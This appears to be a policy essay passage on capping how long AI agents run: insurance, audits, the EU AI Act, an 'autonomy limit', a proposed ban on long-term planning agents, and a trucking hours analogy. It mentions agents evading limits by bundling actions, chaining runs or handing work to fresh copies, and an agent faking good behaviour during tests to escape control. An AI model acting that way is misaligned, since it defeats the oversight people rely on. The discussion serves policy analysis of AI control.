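Insurance could make firms pay regular premiums for the risk of a rare accident. In the earlier example, loosening the cap earned a firm $22 more per job and added $1,000 per job in expected harm, much of which might fall on other people. If the law made the firm insure against all of that harm, the insurer would have to charge at least $1,000 more per job for the looser cap, and the firm would keep the tight one. The manager would see the premium even if no accident appeared in her records. A small firm that could never pay for a $1 million accident would face the same premium as a large one.

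But the insurer would need to know the risk. If it believed that the looser cap added a 0.001% chance of an accident instead of 0.1%, it would charge only $10 more and the firm would loosen the cap. Nobody has good figures on how accidents vary with the length of runs. An insurer also cares about budgets only because they affect claims, so it might give a bigger discount to a firm that takes away its agents' internet access or their permission to delete records.

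Audits could supply some of the missing information. In their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses, though they hadn't verified the repairs OpenAI said it had made. A budget is easier to audit than most safeguards, because an auditor can compare the written limit with records of when runs stopped. But an audit requirement, such as the one in Illinois's SB 315, would support tight budgets only if companies were also required to set them. Otherwise, a company could pass the audit with a cap so high that no run ever reaches it.

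The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating how agents run. Its Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them, intervene and bring them to a safe stop. It also asks that overseers stay aware of people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Unlike a budget, which stops an agent unless somebody extends it, a stop button lets the agent run until somebody presses it. Article 14 sets no maximum running time, so an agent could work for weeks and still comply, provided that people could follow its work and stop it.

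Such rules also fit agents awkwardly. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that many of them assume an AI system is a fixed object that affects the world through a human user, and that agents break this assumption. The developer's agent, for example, changes her company's code while she is asleep.

### A legal limit on autonomous action

A law could limit the length of runs directly. The existing regulatory thresholds that Osogami (2025) identifies in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* apply to the computing used to train a model. For example, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Osogami argues that such thresholds miss agents whose abilities come from long computation after training, and proposes an "autonomy limit", the number of actions an agent may take before a person has to step in.

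Regulators would raise the limit one step at a time, allowing an agent T actions in a row once they had enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carried very low risk. A developer would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the safety evidence. An agent that hadn't finished within the limit could continue under close human supervision.

Osogami would count actions that affect the outside world, such as a request to another company's system, but not the tokens the model uses to reason. This avoids one weakness of a dollar cap, since cheaper tokens wouldn't give the agent more actions. But the developer defines what counts as an action. If running a program counts as one, an agent could write a program that sends a thousand emails and run it as a single action.

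The evidence would also take a long time to collect. A regulator would need about 30,000 runs without a disaster to be 95% confident that the chance of one is below 1 in 10,000 per run. Osogami wants the process to be slow. His limit would still rise a little at a time after a period without accidents, much as limits do in a competitive market. The regulator would differ mainly in requiring far more than a few hundred runs without an accident, and in applying the same requirement to every seller.

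Osogami has no solution for agents that end up working together by chance, and he notes that stored results make it unclear where one run ends and another begins. He suggests making the limit part of the agent's objective, so that it finishes in time or shuts itself down. Agents vary widely in how well they can keep to a requested time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents how long to work, from about a minute to several days. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 typically missed the requested time by a factor of 2.9, and GPT-6 Astra by a factor of 1.2. Asked to work for three hours, Fable 5.1 might stop after one or continue for almost nine, so a legal limit would need a meter outside the model.

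### Restricting the planner

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose that nobody should be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. These agents are algorithms designed to prefer one plan over another when they expect it to serve a goal better over a long period.

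Their reason is that nobody could test such an agent properly. An agent able to escape human control might recognise a test and behave well until its release, and a test that gave it a real chance to escape might end in disaster. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen suggested deciding which systems the rule covers by listing dangerous capabilities and estimating the computing needed to produce them. The rule would exempt systems that only imitate people, but he accepted that it would still catch some harmless ones.

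The proposal restricts how far ahead an agent plans, not how long it runs, so it would not keep budgets tight. It may be easier to enforce than a limit on runs, because training a leading model takes a huge amount of computing, while anyone with a copy of the model can start a run.

Cohen has also designed an agent that comes closer to a bounded run. It talks to a person in a sealed room and earns rewards only during that session. To leave, the person presses a button that ends the session and then opens the door. The agent may predict that its advice will affect the outside world, but it can earn no reward after the session ends, so it has no incentive to influence what happens there. Cohen says such an agent could be built but would be inconvenient for work that needs frequent contact with the economy. The always-on agents now on sale are designed for that contact, and their goals persist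 after each run ends.

### Agreements between competitors

If all sellers kept the same cap, none would lose customers to another because of it. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both said it would make sense to pace AI development, but that would limit how quickly companies build models, not how long customers run them.

An agreement to limit runs would need a common way to measure them. If sellers agreed on eight hours per run, one of them could link three runs through stored notes and sell 24 hours of work. If they capped the whole chain of runs instead, somebody would have to inspect records of what each seller's customers were doing. Customers could also switch to models the agreement doesn't cover. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its own soon, and a customer who runs an open model on her own computers can set any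 budget she likes. An agreement could therefore keep default budgets in place at the largest sellers, which would help if most customers never change them, but it could not limit the budgets of the least careful users.

### A parallel with truck drivers' hours

American trucking is a similar case, where researchers have measured the effects of a government-enforced time limit on a competitive business. Federal law limits truck drivers to 14 hours of work a day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). The limit is meant to reduce fatigue, which by one estimate plays a part in up to 20% of bus and large truck crashes. Most drivers for hire earn more when they deliver more, so the limit costs them money. They used to record their hours in paper logs, which were easy to falsify. In December 2017 the government began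 to require electronic logging devices, which are harder to manipulate, and in April 2018 it increased the penalties for driving without one.

It expected large benefits. University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* gives the official forecast from 2015, which was that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller then compared inspection and accident records from before and after the rule, and summarised the results in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*

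Drivers did keep to the limit more often. Among drivers who owned their own trucks, the share of inspections that found deliberate violations fell from 10.6% before the rule to 8.0% after it began and 6.0% under strict enforcement. It then levelled off, probably because inspections are infrequent. The violation rate at large companies hardly changed, because they already used the devices and had few violations. This suggests that some firms will keep a limit for their own reasons, and that the law mainly affected smaller competitors who had been ignoring it.

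Accidents among owner-drivers rose by 11.6% between 2017 and 2018, while large companies had a small drop that could be due to chance. Citations for unsafe driving rose by over 43% among owner-drivers, from 248 a week to 356, and by 6.5% at large companies. Scott and colleagues think that drivers hurried to make up for lost hours.

The study allowed for changes in the amount of freight and the number of carriers, but its data end in September 2018, so it can't show whether drivers later adapted. Its evidence that accidents didn't fall is also stronger than its evidence that they rose. CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* quotes a critic who accepts the findings on crashes but has seen speeding violations go down, which he or she credits to the equipment that lets companies monitor their trucks' speed.

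For agents, the equivalent of speeding would be skipping tests, taking a forbidden shortcut or putting more copies to work at once. A shared token budget would prevent the extra copies that a limit on clock time allows, but an agent could still save tokens by checking its work less. An agent's owner would have to watch for both, as the trucking regulators apparently had to watch speed as well as hours.

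The comparison with truck drivers fails in several ways. Drivers become dangerous because they get tired, whereas much of the danger from long-running agents seems to come from impossible tasks, which a time limit addresses only indirectly. Drivers also lose income when they stop. Agents don't, although their owners might. Inspectors can stop a truck on a public road and check its logging device, but agents run on private computers. An agent that reaches its limit could also pass its work to a new copy with a fresh budget, which a driver can't do.
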